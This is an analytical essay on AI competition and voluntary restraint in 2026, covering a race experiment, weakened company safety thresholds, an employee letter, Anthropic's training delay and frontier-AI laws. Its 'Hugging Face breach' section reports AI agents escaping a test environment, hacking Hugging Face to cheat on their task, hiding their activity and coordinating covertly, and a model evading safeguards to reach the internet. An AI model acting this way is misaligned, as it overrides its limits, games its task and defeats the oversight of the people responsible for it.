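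The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safe, a player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe than one who was ahead. This result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and the pattern did not hold after a player's own unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these are associations. Each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the regression cannot isolate the effect of one unsafe move.

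A model in which players gradually copy successful strategies predicts that, at a maximum risk of 90%, the best strategy is to start safe and then repeat the rival's last move. But the version that best fits the participants' choices gives payoffs very little influence and allows a lot of random behaviour, so it only modestly supports the idea that they were responding to incentives.

A game like this can show that ordinary people will match a stranger's risky behaviour for a £2 prize, without any special greed or taste for danger, but not how often companies do the same. Companies, unlike the players, have boards, lawyers, reputations and years to negotiate. The setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. Because every participant faced the same kind of rival, the experiment does not test whether less competition would have led them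 to take fewer risks.

If companies do match each other's behavior, that can help as well as harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is stable because a company that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. In the experiment, players were also more likely to switch to the safe option after their rival had chosen it.

### Company thresholds and their revision

Leading AI companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which a model's risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless they reduced it, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that nine of them set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, and eight set conditions for halting development.

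A developer gives up little by promising to pause at a threshold its models are far from reaching. Keeping the promise means giving up more as the models get closer, and only then does it become clear whether the promise changes anything. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at such thresholds. The article adds that the panel included several prominent people who were already very worried about advanced AI.

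METR's count of nine refers to policies that contained thresholds, not companies that had changed them. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* uses the same number for a stronger claim, that nine of the twelve leading companies set thresholds and then moved the goalposts under competitive pressure. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers used the phrase "moving the goalposts" to describe four companies.

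The most detailed study of the changes also contains a "nine of twelve", with yet another meaning. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the twelve companies' policies that could still be found. Only seven companies had issued a new labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment, and in nine of the pairs most of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. Adding up the pairs for each company gives:

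| Company | Revisions compared | Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. The share falls to 48% if every new commitment counts as a strengthening. Neither figure reflects how much each change matters, since deleting a promise to halt development counts the same as deleting a minor reporting duty. The classifications are also open to question because Anthropic's Claude models helped make them, including those for changes to Anthropic's own policy, and also performed the reliability checks. Only Zhu checked the classifications by hand.

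Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that substantially accelerates research compared with the pace of 2020–2024, for example by doubling it. The new definition compares it only with "historical rates" and gives no number, although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without a number, outsiders will find it much harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

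Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision is the most important case because it dropped the company's promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. Zhu found 56 changes that weakened, removed or relocated existing commitments and four that strengthened them. The company also added 26 new commitments.

According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic justified the change by calling safety "a collective action problem", in which the total risk depends on what several developers do. This is the logic of the race models, but a company that wanted to avoid an expensive promise could give the same reason. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports the argument that investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns, so even a well-intentioned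 company has to behave like one that maximises profit.

Both explanations predict the revision, so we can't use it to tell which is right. It does show that the harm to Anthropic's reputation was not enough to deter the company from abandoning a prominent promise. Five months later, the Future of Life Institute still ranked Anthropic first for safety, with a grade of C+.

### The Hugging Face breach

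In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of a group of AI agents during a test of their hacking skills. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes how the agents organised themselves, broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their task. They also hid what they were doing. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had for months been training models that could communicate through what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed this only after the attack.

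After the breach, developers showed the first clear signs of restraint that involved some sacrifice. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had at least partly stopped work to deal with the problem. By mid-August, the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the whole race looked "sort of paused" at the frontier. His *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compares it to a motor race behind a safety car, but notes that the companies had made no formal agreement to slow down. A lull of a few weeks could also come from the ordinary timing of releases.

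In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). No law required the delay, and OpenAI acknowledged that slowing down would weaken its competitive position. This comes close to the evidence one would want, because OpenAI accepted a disadvantage and its reason was more obvious than in the previous pause.

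The pause is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger that had not yet appeared. Agents that escape from a test can damage the company's own systems, frighten its customers and lead to lawsuits, so it has selfish reasons to stop and repair them even if it ignores the risk to everyone else. Incidents seem to make developers act on the risks they face themselves.

### The employees' letter

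Later in July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about the possible automation of AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

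This helps to explain why so many people signed. Mowshowitz notes that someone could support the letter without believing that a slowdown was already necessary or that AI might kill everyone. Soares, who does believe AI might kill everyone, complained that the letter played down the danger.

Support varied a good deal between companies. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, one count gave these shares for the evening of 28 July:

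| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. Most signatories probably risked little because their employers approved, and the letter required nothing of the companies. It is good evidence of what many well-informed people believed, but much weaker evidence that their employers would act on it. Coxon made a larger sacrifice in September, when he resigned from Anthropic over the danger.

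Employees can still influence AI companies, because the companies compete for them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The evidence is also Amodei's account of his own strategy. If it is accurate, reputation works best for practices that are visible and fairly easy to copy.

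### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety and speed, and governments would eventually extend the coordination to countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

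Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Neither man accepted the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

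The promise about evaluators is the most concrete result. OpenAI made it within hours of its main competitor, with no incident that day and no law requiring it, so reputation is a plausible reason. The promise is also relatively easy to keep, since a company can admit evaluators and continue training at full speed. Its value depends on whether the evaluators can reveal secret acceleration. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when acceleration is visible.

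Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the companies saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none would slow down without some assurance that the others would not take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI also had investors to consider, since both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI shares fell in the week after the essay. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. Such a delay could be expensive, although a company may also have financial reasons to wait when investors are nervous.

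The companies could not carry out the rest of the plan alone. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI industry, Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Competition law was another obstacle, because a court may treat rivals that agree to produce less as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, UA.News's Chinese edition reports.

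The voluntary White House accord later that month let each company choose its own speed, so in Gan's model it helps only if it leads to more safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so it is hard to credit the accord with bringing them in.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest. The company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety and security before training the next generation of models. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay.

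UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes what Anthropic did during the pause. Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable moved to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. The company moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers to make theft harder, and dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some, but not most, of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

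Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days is short, but the wait applies to the step that worries him most, using each model to help build a better one.

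Of the voluntary actions in 2026, this delay is the most likely to have been a response to a danger that had not yet caused harm. Anthropic's written policy was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do. The company abandoned its unconditional pledge to pause in February, yet in November it held back without being required to.

How much the delay cost Anthropic is less clear. The company had listed its shares and raised $81.3 billion only eleven days before the announcement. On the day of the announcement the share price rose by 16%, according to UA.News's Chinese edition, although it should have fallen if investors punish caution. But a broker issued its first recommendation of the shares that same day, and they joined a widely used stock index, so nobody can tell how much of the rise, if any, came from the delay. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down may suit the laboratories,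 because each new generation of models costs far more than the last and investors want to see a path to profit. If he is right, the delay was less of a sacrifice than it seemed.

Critics see another commercial motive. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, called Amodei's proposals for regulation an attempt at regulatory capture. This motive would explain Anthropic's calls for rules better than its decision to delay its own model, although a delay could make its campaign more convincing. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed that the industry needs a slowdown. UA.News's Chinese edition notes that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company.

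OpenAI answered the same day with its own essay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improve. Before moving to the next level, a company would have to show that it had reliable protection against the risks at that level. But they did not say what should happen to a company that broke the rules.

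By the logic of the race models, Anthropic's restraint is more likely to last if OpenAI, its closest rival, also gives up some time.

### Laws already in force

Amodei thinks only a law can make every company comply. The laws now in force mostly require companies to write down their safety policies and follow them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

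Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must also review their framework at least once a year, explain how and why they changed it, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

These rules have changed what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all produced fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Zhu shows that Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance document, whose promise to explain changes within 30 days follows the California law almost word for word. The timing and wording make the law a much better explanation for these changes than concern about reputation or a response to an incident.

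But writing a fuller document costs a large company very little. The institute judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. A company that finds its own threshold too strict can also change it, as long as it publishes the change and explains why.

Requiring developers to follow their own policies could discourage ambitious promises, since breaking one may now be illegal. Zhu's figures show no sign of this so far. Before California's law took effect, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards, counting only revisions for which the company gave some explanation.

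Companies did not become more open about their revisions either. For 60% of the changes made before the law took effect, a reader of the company's own explanation could not have identified the change or could have learned only roughly what kind of commitment had changed. Afterwards the figure was 67%. These comparisons rest on three revisions before the law and five after it, so they can't show that the law had no effect. They show that companies can satisfy a duty to justify a revision without listing what they revised. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.
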